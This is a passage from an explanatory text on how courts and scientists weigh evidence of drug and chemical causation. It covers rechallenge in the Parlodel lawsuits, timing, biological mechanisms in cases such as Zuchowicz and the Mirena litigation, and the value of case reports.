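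Another woman reported partial paralysis of her left arm and leg after her first dose. It soon passed. She took the drug again with her doctor present, knowing what it was, and had essentially the same symptoms. The plaintiffs implied that she had suffered a stroke, but the report contained no evidence of one. Both neurologists who examined her doubted that the symptoms were real and thought a psychological cause most likely. One said that if they were real, low blood pressure might explain them, but Kulig and Petro needed evidence that the drug raised blood pressure.

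The plaintiffs in *Rider* emphasized seven rechallenge reports. Three did not concern women who had recently given birth, which matters because the risk of stroke rises sharply after childbirth. Of the other four, three measured outcomes such as high blood pressure, coronary spasm, hallucinations or headache, but not stroke or seizure.

### Why most judges excluded the evidence

Tina Glastetter, aged 36, had a brain haemorrhage on day 13 of a 14-day course of Parlodel. Kulig testified that rechallenge was "powerful evidence", though not necessarily proof, and that regulators and manufacturers relied heavily on it. In *Glastetter v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp*, Webber (2000) nevertheless excluded Kulig and the other expert because they had no reliable evidence that Parlodel can cause a brain haemorrhage. The Eighth Circuit affirmed in 2001.

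In *Hollander*, another stroke case, trial judge Thompson thought the rechallenge reports were too few to matter and had the same defects as other case reports. The Tenth Circuit affirmed his ruling in 2002. Gilbert (2001), in *Caraker v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp*, agreed with both trial judges and added that the reports lacked adequate controls and did not systematically investigate the mechanism.

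A single case can be informative, but the objection to the number of reports still has some force, because doctors are more likely to publish a restart if the symptom returns. If many patients resumed the drug, a few would have got worse by coincidence, and their cases would be the ones in journals. Gilbert's point about mechanism is weaker. A rechallenge can show that a drug produces an effect without explaining how, just as a person can learn which switch controls a light without knowing the wiring.

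Roney gave a better reason. Bonnie Rider and Bridget Siharath had suffered haemorrhagic strokes, in which a blood vessel bursts, and none of the patients in the reports had. He accepted that a rechallenge is like a controlled study with one subject and can be particularly useful, but these reports suggested at most that Parlodel might narrow an artery in one place. The experts had no reliable evidence that the drug raised blood pressure enough to burst a vessel in the brain. Its established effect was to lower blood pressure, and its label reported substantial falls in almost 30% of women studied after childbirth.

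Lee (2003), in *Soldo v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp*, rejected the same theory after appointing three experts to review the plaintiff's methods. Petro had conceded that a single-patient trial was a proper way to test whether a drug causes a reaction, and that no such trial had shown that bromocriptine causes stroke.

The timing of Lisa Soldo's own exposure was also doubtful. She had her stroke on January 18, 1991, about nine days after her prescription should have run out, but she testified that she had finished it only a day or two before. Her experts put the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, at anywhere from 3 to 100 hours. If she took the last tablet 24 hours before the stroke, the amount left in her blood could have been anywhere from 1/256 of the original level to most of it.

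### Why an Alabama judge admitted it

Melissa Globetti was 33 and healthy when she had a heart attack five or six days after the birth of her sixth child, while taking Parlodel. Her angiogram showed no clot or other blockage, and her doctors concluded that a coronary spasm was responsible. Putnam let her experts testify that the drug had caused it. They relied on the French rechallenge, animal studies, case reports and medical textbooks. One expert had also examined heart tissue from a woman who died of a heart attack while taking Parlodel, and found signs of spasm in an otherwise healthy artery.

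The French report is far more relevant to Globetti's case than to a haemorrhagic stroke. It described the same harm in a woman of nearly the same age who had recently given birth, and the test dose was the same as each of Globetti's doses. It does not establish that the drug caused Globetti's heart attack. Her first cardiologist knew of the possible link with Parlodel but thought the spasm was spontaneous, and she had taken the drug after some or all of her earlier deliveries without this harm. If the drug causes spasms only occasionally, those earlier courses are weak evidence that it didn't cause this one, but they show that it doesn't always affect her.

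On the Naranjo scale, she gets 2 points because the heart attack followed the drug and 1 for objective evidence. If her doctors had ruled out other causes, she gets another 2, and the total of 5 makes Parlodel a "probable" cause. But if a spontaneous spasm counts as another possible cause, she loses a point instead, and the total of 2 makes the drug only a "possible" cause. A point for earlier reports would not change either category. The scale cannot settle the dispute between her doctors, because the assessor has to decide whether other causes were ruled out in order to calculate the score.

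Putnam also pointed out that heart attacks after childbirth, at 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 births, are too rare for a practical population study. This explains why the study is missing, but it does not strengthen the remaining evidence, and a judge who admits weak evidence because nothing better is available has changed the standard of proof. Putnam's better argument was that the French doctors had reproduced the suspected harm under observation, whereas none of the stroke plaintiffs had evidence of this kind.

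Putnam criticized the trial rulings in *Hollander* and *Brumbaugh*, a seizure case, for demanding something close to scientific certainty. A year later, after another hearing, he also refused to give Sandoz judgment on causation in the cases of Elizabeth Brasher and Ruby Quinn (*Brasher v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp*, Putnam, 2001). He had already said that much of his reasoning in *Globetti* would apply to their cases.

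Alabama is in the Eleventh Circuit, but that court's decision in *Rider* nine months later did not overrule him. The court considered only whether the trial judge in *Rider* had abused his discretion by excluding the evidence. It did not decide that every judge would have to exclude it, or that Parlodel could not cause a heart attack. *Globetti* and *Rider* are both defensible on the French report, because the report measured coronary spasm and only Globetti's claim was about coronary spasm.

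### What later evidence says about bromocriptine

The FDA approved Parlodel for suppressing lactation in 1980, and by an estimate that Lee cites, at least ten million American women had used it for this by 1994. In 1988 an FDA advisory committee found insufficient evidence that it caused strokes or seizures after childbirth. A year later the committee concluded that women did not need a drug for the breast engorgement that Parlodel was meant to prevent. Sandoz withdrew the drug for this use in August 1994, and the FDA ended its approval of the use in January 1995. The label later listed 72 seizures, 30 strokes and nine heart attacks among American women who had taken Parlodel after giving birth, but stated that a causal relationship had not been established.

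The plaintiffs treated the withdrawal as evidence of causation. Roney replied that the FDA had only weighed possible risks against a limited benefit, which takes less evidence than proving a cause in court. When a drug does little good, a regulator has reason to stop its use even if the danger is uncertain.

The population studies in *Soldo* did not settle the matter either. One covered 280,096 deliveries and found ten strokes after childbirth, only one of them in a woman who had taken Parlodel. The relative risk was 8.4, but this was not statistically significant and is close to meaningless because it rests on one exposed patient. A larger study, of 533,816 deliveries, gave a relative risk of 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 2.64, which is compatible with both no effect and more than a doubling of the risk. A third study found far fewer strokes among users, but it extrapolated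 the number of users from two years of pharmacy records, and the journal that first accepted it declined to publish it after the plaintiffs' lawyer complained.

After reports of serious reactions in France, the European Medicines Agency advised doctors in 2014 not to use bromocriptine routinely to suppress lactation, and to reserve it for women with a medical reason to stop lactating, such as the loss of a baby. It also advised against giving the drug to women at higher risk of serious side effects, including those with high blood pressure or heart disease. Meanwhile, doctors began using bromocriptine to treat a rare form of heart failure that develops around childbirth. A German trial of that treatment, published in 2017, had 63 patients. Even if none of them had a stroke, the rule of three would exclude only stroke rates above about 1 in 21.

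The later evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that bromocriptine occasionally causes coronary spasm in women who have just given birth. The evidence that it causes haemorrhagic stroke is still weak, so neither side has been proved right.

### When timing is the only evidence

Most plaintiffs have no evidence from restarting the exposure and can show only that their illness began after it. In December 1993, Carol Heller's family laid new carpet in their home in Pennsylvania, and late that month she developed breathing problems. Her allergist, Joseph Papano, blamed chemicals from the carpet, largely because of the timing. In *Heller v. Shaw Indus., Inc*, Becker (1999) upheld the exclusion of Papano's opinion.

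Papano had testified that a reaction to such chemicals would typically occur within 24 hours, but Heller's symptoms began a week or two after the carpet arrived. The family moved out in April 1994 and had the carpet removed on May 5. When they went back six days later, Heller began wheezing again, even though the carpet was gone and a test that day found almost none of the chemicals in the air. Her husband, whose illness Papano also attributed to the carpet, already had symptoms before it was installed. Becker called the timing "questionable at best and exculpatory at worst".

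But he disagreed with the trial judge's legal view that Papano needed published studies linking the carpet to the illness. If the Hellers had reacted promptly to the new carpet and stayed well after its removal, the timing might have supported Papano's opinion. Becker took an example from *Cavallo v. Star Enterprise*, in which a woman blamed her health problems on fumes from spilled jet fuel. If a person is "doused with chemical X" and immediately develops a symptom, there is less need for published research. The *Cavallo* court had offered this as an exception, and it excluded the experts in its own case mainly because no scientific literature supported their theory.

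The Fifth Circuit took a stricter view in *Moore v. Ashland Chemical* (1998). A truck driver developed a lung disorder after breathing toluene fumes while cleaning up a leak. He also smoked and had recently had pneumonia. The court held that timing deserves little weight when few studies support the doctor's conclusion, unless the facts are as compelling as in the *Cavallo* example.

*Heller* and *Moore* differ less over that example than over the cases between it and an obvious coincidence. Timing is stronger evidence when the symptom was less likely to have begun then anyway. If a person has a symptom about once a year, the chance that it begins in a particular hour is about 1 in 8,800, but in a particular fortnight it is about 1 in 26. An immediate reaction can therefore be good evidence even without a study, while an illness that starts two weeks later usually is not. *Moore* is too strict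 if it prevents a doctor from making this distinction. But a court also has to remember that among millions of people who take a drug for two weeks, some will fall ill during those weeks by chance, and they are the ones most likely to sue.

### Harms that happen only once

The damage from a stroke doesn't disappear when the patient stops taking a drug. Many stroke patients regain some movement over the following months whatever caused the stroke, so a partial recovery wouldn't show that the drug caused hers. No responsible doctor would give her the drug again to see whether she has another stroke. If she took it again by mistake and did have one, the drug might not be the cause, because the first stroke would have raised her risk. Researchers who switch parts of an AI model off and on can undo any change left by the first test by restoring the model to its earlier state.

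Cancer usually develops over years, and removing the exposure seldom makes a tumour shrink. Some lymphomas in transplant patients are an exception and can shrink when doctors reduce the drugs that suppress the immune system. For most cancers, a doctor cannot infer from a lack of improvement whether the exposure caused the tumour, because the tumour would keep growing even if the exposure had caused it. If the patient has died, doctors cannot stop or restart the exposure to see what changes.

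Doctors can sometimes restart the exposure and watch for a milder, temporary effect, as the French doctors did when they looked for a narrowed artery rather than another heart attack. The plaintiff then needs evidence about the mechanism to show that the milder effect can lead to the injury she suffered.

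## Biological mechanism as proof

A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. The French report on Parlodel supplied one step, from the drug to a narrowed artery, and Melissa Globetti's experts had to supply the rest. Other plaintiffs offer the whole chain in place of a population study. Judges have reacted very differently to such evidence, partly because they use "mechanism" to mean a plausible story, a pathway researchers have shown in the laboratory, or a trace of that pathway in the plaintiff's body.

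### A story, a tested pathway and a trace

An expert's account is only a plausible story if each step fits what scientists know about the body but nobody has checked that the product triggers those steps. Some of the Parlodel experts argued this way when they reasoned that the drug must narrow arteries because chemically related drugs do. The body has so many interacting parts that a clever expert can connect almost any drug to almost any disease, so a plausible story does little to distinguish harmful drugs from harmless ones.

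A long story is also less likely to be true than any of its steps. Suppose that a chain has four steps, and that each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole chain is then right with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

which falls short of the civil standard, although every step taken alone would meet it easily. Each step needs a probability of a little over 84% before the chain is more likely than not. A broken chain doesn't prove that the product is safe, since it may cause the harm by some other route, but the expert then has to find evidence for that route.

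Laboratory work on animals or human cells can replace some of these guesses with observations. It shows that a step can happen at the dose the researchers used, which is evidence of general causation. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) adds that knowing how a chemical does its damage helps scientists judge whether a result in animals will hold in people. But the plaintiff may have had a much smaller dose, and a living body may break the chemical down or compensate for its effects. Even evidence for every step in a pathway doesn't show that the pathway operated in this plaintiff.

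To show that a drug caused a patient's illness, doctors have to find a trace of the harm, such as an antibody or a pattern of tissue damage. Finding the drug in her blood shows only that she took it. The value of a trace depends on how often it appears in patients whose illness has another cause. If 90% of patients harmed by the drug have the trace and only 5% of other patients do, finding it multiplies the odds that the drug was the cause by 90/5, or 18. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, a probability of 82%. Many illnesses leave no such distinctive trace. Eaton and colleagues say that each chemical tends to produce its own pattern of effects, but that some effects, such as the headache, nausea and fatigue that nervous system poisons can cause, have many other causes.

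A trace is usually stronger evidence than a laboratory pathway, and a laboratory pathway is stronger than a story. Legal rules do not always require the stronger evidence. The safety data sheet in *Westberry* warned only of irritation, and the *Althen* test for vaccine injuries requires a medical theory. Interpretability researchers look for something like a trace when they examine the computations behind an AI model's output.

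### An overdose nobody had studied

In February 1989 a naval hospital pharmacy in Connecticut gave Patricia Zuchowicz a prescription for Danocrine, a drug for endometriosis, with instructions to take 1,600 milligrams a day, twice the maximum dose. She took that dose for a month, then 800 milligrams a day for about two months. During this time she had chest pains, a racing heart, swelling and fatigue, and in the summer she became short of breath. In October doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, in which high pressure in the artery to the lungs strains the right side of the heart. "Primary" means that no other heart or lung disease accounts for it. She was waiting for a lung transplant when she became pregnant, which made her ineligible, and she died in December 1991, a month after her son was born.

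The government admitted that prescribing the overdose was negligent and disputed only causation. After a trial without a jury, the judge awarded her estate just over a million dollars. Writing for the Second Circuit in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Calabresi (1998) upheld the award.

An epidemiological study was not possible because a national registry had recorded only 197 cases of the disease between the mid-1980s and 1992, and hardly anyone had ever taken so much Danocrine. So the estate relied on two experts. Richard Matthay, a lung specialist at Yale who had treated her, ruled out the other heart and lung diseases that raise this pressure, and the drugs already known to cause the primary form. He also compared her illness with cases that doctors had traced to other drugs, including cancer drugs that damage the lungs in other ways, and found the timing and course very similar.

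Randall Tackett, a pharmacologist, supplied the mechanism. He said that the overdose lowered Zuchowicz's estrogen and raised her insulin, free testosterone and progesterone, and that together these changes damaged the lining of the blood vessels in her lungs. The damaged lining, in his account, then released too much of the substances that make vessels contract. Tackett had studies showing that such hormones can disturb the lining. The mechanism was only partly tested, since some steps had laboratory support but nobody had followed the whole chain from a Danocrine overdose to the disease. Calabresi does not mention any measurement of Zuchowicz's own hormones.

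Calabresi held that Matthay's testimony alone was enough to show that Danocrine had caused the illness, although lawyers sometimes cite the case as a victory for mechanism. As in other cases that rely on elimination, Matthay could not exclude a cause that nobody has identified. The rarity of both the disease and the overdose helps the estate more than Calabresi recognized. Suppose that 100 women had ever taken such an overdose, and that the disease strikes one woman in a million in any half-year. The chance that even one of the 100 would develop it by coincidence within six months is about 1 in 10,000. This figure somewhat overstates the estate's case, because many other patients take unusual overdoses of other drugs, and any who fell ill by coincidence would be the ones who sued. With 1,000 such groups of 100 patients, the chance of at least one coincidence is nearly 10%.

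The estate also had to show that the excess dose was responsible, since the government had been negligent only in doubling the dose. Calabresi relied on reasoning from accident law. In 1920 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, considered a night-time collision involving a vehicle without lights. The law requires lights to prevent such collisions, so Cardozo treated their absence as enough evidence of the cause unless the driver could show, for instance, that bright street lamps had made them unnecessary. Calabresi argued that the FDA similarly limits doses because higher ones often bring more side effects, so when a patient on an unapproved dose suffers one, a court may generally infer that the excess caused it. Matthay had also testified that the timing pointed to the overdose.

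Calabresi's rule is incomplete as an inference about probability. If doubling a dose raises the risk of a side effect by half, the extra dose accounts for only one in three of the cases among overdosed patients. Nobody knew how steeply the risk from Danocrine rises with the dose. The rule is better understood as a decision about who should lose when the evidence cannot settle causation. It is easier to defend that way, because the government made the mistake that left the question unanswerable. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls *Zuchowicz* the most provocative case of its kind and says that courts often have only intuition to judge when such reasoning is valid.

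As in *Rider*, the appeals court also deferred to the trial judge, so another judge might have rejected the same experts.

### When the physiology is unknown

A year later the Fifth Circuit demanded far more. Maxine Black slipped on mayonnaise in a Texas supermarket in September 1993 and hurt her back and arm. Her pain persisted, although every objective test came back normal. The following year Mary Reyna, a pain specialist, diagnosed her with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain, poor sleep and fatigue. Reyna proposed that physical trauma from the fall had caused "hormonal changes", which had then caused the fibromyalgia. A magistrate judge awarded Black nearly $300,000.

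Jones (1999), in *Black v. Food Lion, Inc*, reversed the part of the award that depended on fibromyalgia. Reyna had taken a history, looked for other causes, and attributed the fibromyalgia to the fall because she found none. Jones replied that by this logic a jolt on a ride at Disney World could also have been the cause. Specialists had concluded in a consensus report that there was too little evidence to say whether trauma causes fibromyalgia, and Reyna conceded that she had found a contributing event and not the cause.

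The result is sound, since Reyna had only a vague story. But Jones gave a much broader reason. She wrote that medical testimony about causation presupposes that scientists understand how the disease develops and know what triggers it. A court that applied this literally in the 1950s would have had to reject the link between smoking and lung cancer because the biology was obscure, even though the population studies were already strong. The Ninth Circuit had avoided this mistake when *Daubert* returned to it in 1995. It said that plaintiffs can prove causation without knowing precisely how the damage occurred if their other proof is compelling enough. Jones's requirement makes more sense if it applies only to plaintiffs who, like Black, have no other good evidence.

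In 2003 the Fifth Circuit returned to fibromyalgia in *Vargas v. Lee*, a case about a collision with a tractor trailer, and again held that a trial judge should have excluded the testimony.

### Three theories for one disease

The litigation over Mirena produced more sophisticated mechanisms than Reyna's. Mirena is a contraceptive device that sits in the womb and releases levonorgestrel, a synthetic hormone. More than 850 women claimed that the hormone caused their idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of fluid that raises pressure in the skull and can damage sight. In 2018 a federal judge in New York excluded all seven of their experts on general causation.

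Three of these experts relied mainly on mechanism. Philip Darney, a gynaecologist, argued that male hormones cause the disease and that levonorgestrel acts like a male hormone. Conrad Johanson, a neuroscientist, argued that levonorgestrel binds to receptors for male hormones in the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the brain's fluid, and causes it to make too much fluid. Vincenzo Salpietro, a paediatric neurologist, also blamed overproduction but proposed that levonorgestrel acts on a different receptor, which helps regulate salt.

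The judge went through the chains step by step. Most researchers who had taken a position thought the fluid builds up because the body absorbs too little of it, not because it makes too much. The study Johanson cited for overproduction had concluded that overproduction was not an important factor in most patients. For the effect of male hormones, the closest evidence was an experiment that added testosterone to a line of rat cells. But levonorgestrel binds to the relevant receptor only 22% as strongly as the standard male hormone. Salpietro's chain required progesterone-like hormones to switch his receptor on, but the studies he cited mostly found that they block it, and Johanson agreed with those studies.

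None of the three experts had connected levonorgestrel with the disease before the litigation. Johanson said that testing the hormone on the cells in question would take a week, but he had not done it. He called his theory a "plausible working model", which seems a fair description of all three theories. The experts began with the conclusion and then looked for a mechanism to support it. If the argument needs every step, the judge was right to insist that each one be reliable, because the chance that they all hold can be no higher than the chance that the weakest one does.

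The women also had some population data, but it was no better. One study found that the disease was more common among Mirena users, but it did not adjust for weight. Obese women develop the disease at nearly 20 times the rate of women of normal weight, and doctors prescribe Mirena disproportionately to heavier women, so the device and the disease would tend to occur together even if Mirena did not cause it. Another study's lead author later withdrew the half of his findings that pointed to Mirena. The plaintiffs' lawyers had retained him as an expert, which the study did not disclose.

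The Second Circuit affirmed in 2020, holding that the trial judge had a duty to take a hard look at the experts' methods, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *In Re* (2020). The same court had been much more lenient in *Zuchowicz*, but there Matthay could point to a patient who fell ill soon after an exceptionally high dose, while the Mirena experts were trying to prove general causation from the mechanistic chain alone.

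### A mechanism that points the other way

Defendants can also use mechanism, as Novartis did when it was sued over its eczema cream, Elidel. In *Perry v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp*, Dalzell (2008) excluded the two experts who blamed the cream for two-year-old Andreas Perry's lymphoma. They had based their argument on lymphomas in transplant patients, but his arose from T cells, not B cells, and developed too soon.

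The cell type matters biologically. Many transplant lymphomas begin in B cells infected with the Epstein–Barr virus, which T cells normally keep under control. Drugs that weaken the T cells let the infected B cells multiply. This mechanism explains a B-cell cancer well but gives no reason to expect a T-cell cancer. The short interval is a separate problem, because a tumour needs time to grow.

Despite both mismatches, Elidel might still cause T-cell cancers by another route, but the experts could not then rely on the evidence from transplant patients, which was the best they had. Reyna's theory in *Black* was so vague that hardly any finding could have contradicted it. The Perrys' theory was specific enough to test and it failed, which hurt their case but gave the court better information.

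### Clots after a COVID-19 vaccine

One of the strongest examples of mechanism as evidence comes from the spring of 2021. Doctors in several European countries were seeing patients with blood clots in unusual places, often the veins that drain the brain, a week or two after a first dose of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The patients were also short of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, which is odd for people with clots. The vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells.

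Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination*, described 11 patients in Germany and Austria. Nine were women, the median age was 36, and six died. Their illness resembled a reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. In that reaction, patients form antibodies against the protein platelet factor 4 (PF4), and these antibodies activate the platelets, which clump together and run low. None of the 11 had taken heparin before falling ill, yet those whose blood the researchers could test had such antibodies.

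The group then mixed platelets with serum from 28 patients who had tested positive for the antibodies. When they added PF4, all 28 samples activated the platelets. Blocking the receptor through which antibodies act on platelets stopped the activation. The group had therefore found the antibodies in patients and shown in the laboratory that they could do the damage. Schultz, Sørvoll and colleagues (2021) reported the same antibodies in five patients among roughly 130,000 people vaccinated in Norway.

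A positive antibody test does not prove causation by itself. Thiele, Ulm and colleagues (2021) tested 281 healthy vaccinated people and found some antibody against PF4 in 19 of them, but none of the 19 samples activated platelets. The antibody rates were similar after the AstraZeneca vaccine and Pfizer's, which contains no adenovirus. A court would therefore learn much more from testing whether a sample activates platelets than from the antibody result alone.

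Population data published within a month of the German and Norwegian reports agreed with them. Pottegård, Lund and colleagues (2021) followed about 281,000 people in Denmark and Norway who had received the vaccine. They found seven clots in the veins of the brain, against 0.3 expected from general population rates, a ratio of about 20. The formula (RR − 1)/RR gives a 95% probability that the vaccine caused such a clot. For clots in any vein, they found 59 against an expected 30, a ratio of 1.97, which gives a probability of 49%. On these figures, a patient with an ordinary clot in the leg would just miss the civil standard of proof, but a positive platelet test could raise the probability well above it.

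The trials before authorization were very unlikely to detect the problem. About 12,000 people in the trials received the vaccine, so even if none of them had a brain clot, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 1 in 4,000. The excess of brain clots in Denmark and Norway was 2.5 per 100,000, or 1 in 40,000.

Researchers took much longer to learn why the antibodies form. In 2023 doctors described unvaccinated patients who developed the same disorder after an ordinary adenovirus infection, which suggested that the trigger was the adenovirus used in the vaccine rather than the coronavirus gene added to it. Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, traced the response to protein VII, which packs the adenovirus's DNA. Part of this protein resembles part of PF4. Antibody-producing cells mutate as they adapt to an infection,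 and in these patients a cell that recognized protein VII had acquired a mutation that replaced one positively charged amino acid in its antibody with a negatively charged one. PF4 is strongly positive, so the altered antibody bound to it. Antibodies that the researchers rebuilt without the mutation bound PF4 much less well. The need for a chance mutation helps to explain why so few vaccinated people fell ill.

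Before this explanation was available, AstraZeneca admitted in a February 2024 filing to the High Court in London that the vaccine can in very rare cases cause the syndrome. It added that the causal mechanism was unknown, and it still disputed specific causation. Scientists by then understood how the antibodies cause clots but not what triggers the antibodies. A judge who applied Jones's words in *Black* strictly might therefore have excluded testimony that the vaccine can cause the syndrome, even though the manufacturer had conceded it.

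### Drugs that worked and killed

The opposite happened with encainide and flecainide, two drugs that steady the heartbeat. After a heart attack, people often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Because the drugs suppress these beats, many doctors concluded that the drugs would save lives, and prescribed them for that purpose before anyone had tested this in a trial.

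The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to confirm that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. The researchers enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. The drug had therefore already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison, including those who were then given the placebo.

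Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Dummy pill (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

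The relative risk of death was 2.4. The researchers had stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989, when the excess deaths became clear, and continued with a third, moricizine. Moricizine was also harmful. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it.

The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which they could measure, but wrong to assume that this would remove the danger. The beats may have been largely a sign of damaged muscle rather than the cause of death. The drugs also slow the electrical signal through the heart, and in scarred muscle a slow signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. Because a drug can act through several pathways, evidence about one of them does not establish its net effect.

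Doctors could not have discovered flecainide's harm by examining patients one at a time, because sudden death is common after a heart attack and the deaths the drug caused looked like any other. The clots linked to the vaccine were so rare and distinctive that a few patients were enough to raise the alarm, and those patients' blood contained evidence tying the illness to a biological pathway. Mechanistic evidence is most useful for harms like this. There is no good substitute for counting cases across a population when a drug makes a common event more common.

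### Whether a causal claim needs both

Philosophers of medicine have argued over whether either kind of evidence can establish causation by itself. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, hold that to establish a causal claim, scientists normally need both an association, meaning that the effect is more common when the cause is present, and a mechanism that accounts for it. An association may be due to some other difference between the groups, as with weight in the Mirena studies, and another mechanism may cancel or outweigh the one identified, as in CAST.

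One of their examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who in 1847 had staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. Deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. Most of his colleagues still rejected his conclusion that matter from corpses had been causing the deaths, and medicine accepted it only after germ theory supplied a mechanism. The case supports the thesis as a description of what happened, but the thesis is less attractive as advice, because women died while the doctors waited for an explanation.

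Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making*, argues that good controlled studies can establish causation by themselves. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain some seventy years before anyone explained how. He also thinks that reasoning from mechanisms is less dependable than its defenders suppose, because scientists often know only part of the chain and the body reacts in complicated ways. CAST is a standard example. He would still count an inference from a mechanism as evidence if the chain has no important gaps and the reasoning allows for the body's complexity.

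In *Mechanistic Evidence*, Illari (2011) answers part of this by separating what evidence is about from the method that produced it. The thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it. A large randomized trial can supply such evidence, because once it has made chance and bias unlikely, the remaining explanation is that the drug affects the patient. Defenders can also cite CAST in support, since doctors had prescribed the drugs on the basis of a mechanism, without evidence of an association with survival. Under the thesis, they should have waited for that evidence.

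This reply defends the thesis but also makes it less controversial. If a good trial counts as evidence of both association and mechanism, Howick can agree with almost all of the thesis, and the only major dispute left is how much scientists should trust weaker studies. The thesis still matters for those studies, because an observational study with a relative risk of 1.5 is much more convincing if researchers have also traced the biological pathway, and much less convincing if they have looked carefully for one and found nothing.

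The thesis concerns what scientists may regard as established, whereas a civil court needs only a probability above 50%. Zuchowicz's estate had no evidence of an association, and its proposed mechanism had untested steps, so no scientist following Russo and Williamson would have regarded it as established that Danocrine causes pulmonary hypertension. The trial judge could still reasonably find it more likely than not that the drug had caused Zuchowicz's. Jones, however, asked Black for more than the thesis requires of scientists. She wanted a known process, while Russo and Williamson, on Illari's reading, would accept good evidence that a process exists.

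## Case reports and how often they proved right

A plaintiff who has neither a population study nor a tested mechanism can often still point to other patients who fell ill after the same exposure. Doctors publish case reports, which describe one or a few such patients, and send similar accounts to regulators. Aronson (2003), in *Anecdotes as evidence*, found that case reports made up about a third of the 3,252 publications in one yearly review of drug side effects.

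### What a case report leaves out

A good case report gives the patient's age and medical history, the dose, the dates the patient started the drug and became ill, the test results, and the other causes the doctor considered. It has no comparison group, so it does not show how often similar people fall ill without the drug. It also does not show how many people took the drug and stayed well.

Collecting more reports does not fill these gaps. The number of reports, R, depends on four quantities:

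R = n × (b + d) × f

Here n is the number of users, b is the risk of the illness from other causes, d is the extra risk from the drug, and f is the fraction of cases that doctors report. Suppose a regulator has 100 reports about a drug with a million users, and doctors report one case in ten, so there were 1,000 cases. If b is 1 in 1,000, the drug need not have caused any of them. If b is 1 in 100,000, other causes account for about 10 cases and the drug for about 990.

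The regulator would have the same 100 reports either way, and usually does not know n or f. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) stresses that databases of such reports do not record how many people took the drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Reports may also rise without any rise in cases, because doctors may report a larger fraction of cases after a news story.

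### When a few cases are enough

A few reports can be strong evidence if the illness almost never occurs without the exposure. Suppose that 100,000 people take a drug for a year, and that one person in a million normally gets a certain disease each year. The expected number of cases among the users is 0.1, and the probability of three or more by chance is about 1 in 6,500. If one person in 1,000 normally gets the disease each year, about 100 users would get it without the drug, so three reports are no evidence that the drug causes it.

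Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, discusses five patients, described in 1963, who developed Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Few people take degraded tetracycline and few develop the syndrome, so Venning thought five patients with both left no reasonable doubt that the drug was the cause.

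The vaginal cancers in the Boston study of DES were almost as clear. The eight patients were aged 15 to 22 and had clear-cell adenocarcinoma, which Massachusetts General Hospital had never before diagnosed in women so young. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it was responsible. Seven of the eight mothers had taken it.

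Those seven mothers were not enough to implicate the drug, because doctors prescribed DES to prevent miscarriage and may have done so often at that hospital. If half of all pregnant women there had taken it, at least seven of any eight mothers would have done so about 3.5% of the time. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues, who published the study in 1971, therefore chose 32 women for comparison, four for each patient, and none of their mothers had taken DES. In seven of the eight groups of five, only the patient's mother had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the probability that the one mother who took it would be the patient's in all seven groups is (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000.

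The comparison also gave some evidence against another possible explanation, that the troubled pregnancies had caused the cancer and DES was only a sign of them. Some mothers in the comparison group had also bled during pregnancy or miscarried before, but their daughters did not have the cancer.

Even so, the study could not show how many exposed daughters would develop the cancer. At first people feared that a large share would. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) reports a risk of about 1 in 1,000 up to the age of 34, based on a registry of cases. The cancer can also occur without DES, whereas asbestosis is caused only by asbestos. Researchers obtained the pregnancy histories of 66 mothers of patients in the registry, and found that 49 had taken DES or a related drug and eight had taken neither. A patient whose mother took DES can still be nearly certain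 of the cause, because the cancer is so rare in other young women.

*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of drug reaction that a single well-documented case can prove. The most direct is a deposit of the drug itself, such as a kidney stone consisting almost entirely of triamterene, a drug that increases urine output. If the stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. In the second kind, the location or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when a cancer drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue around it.

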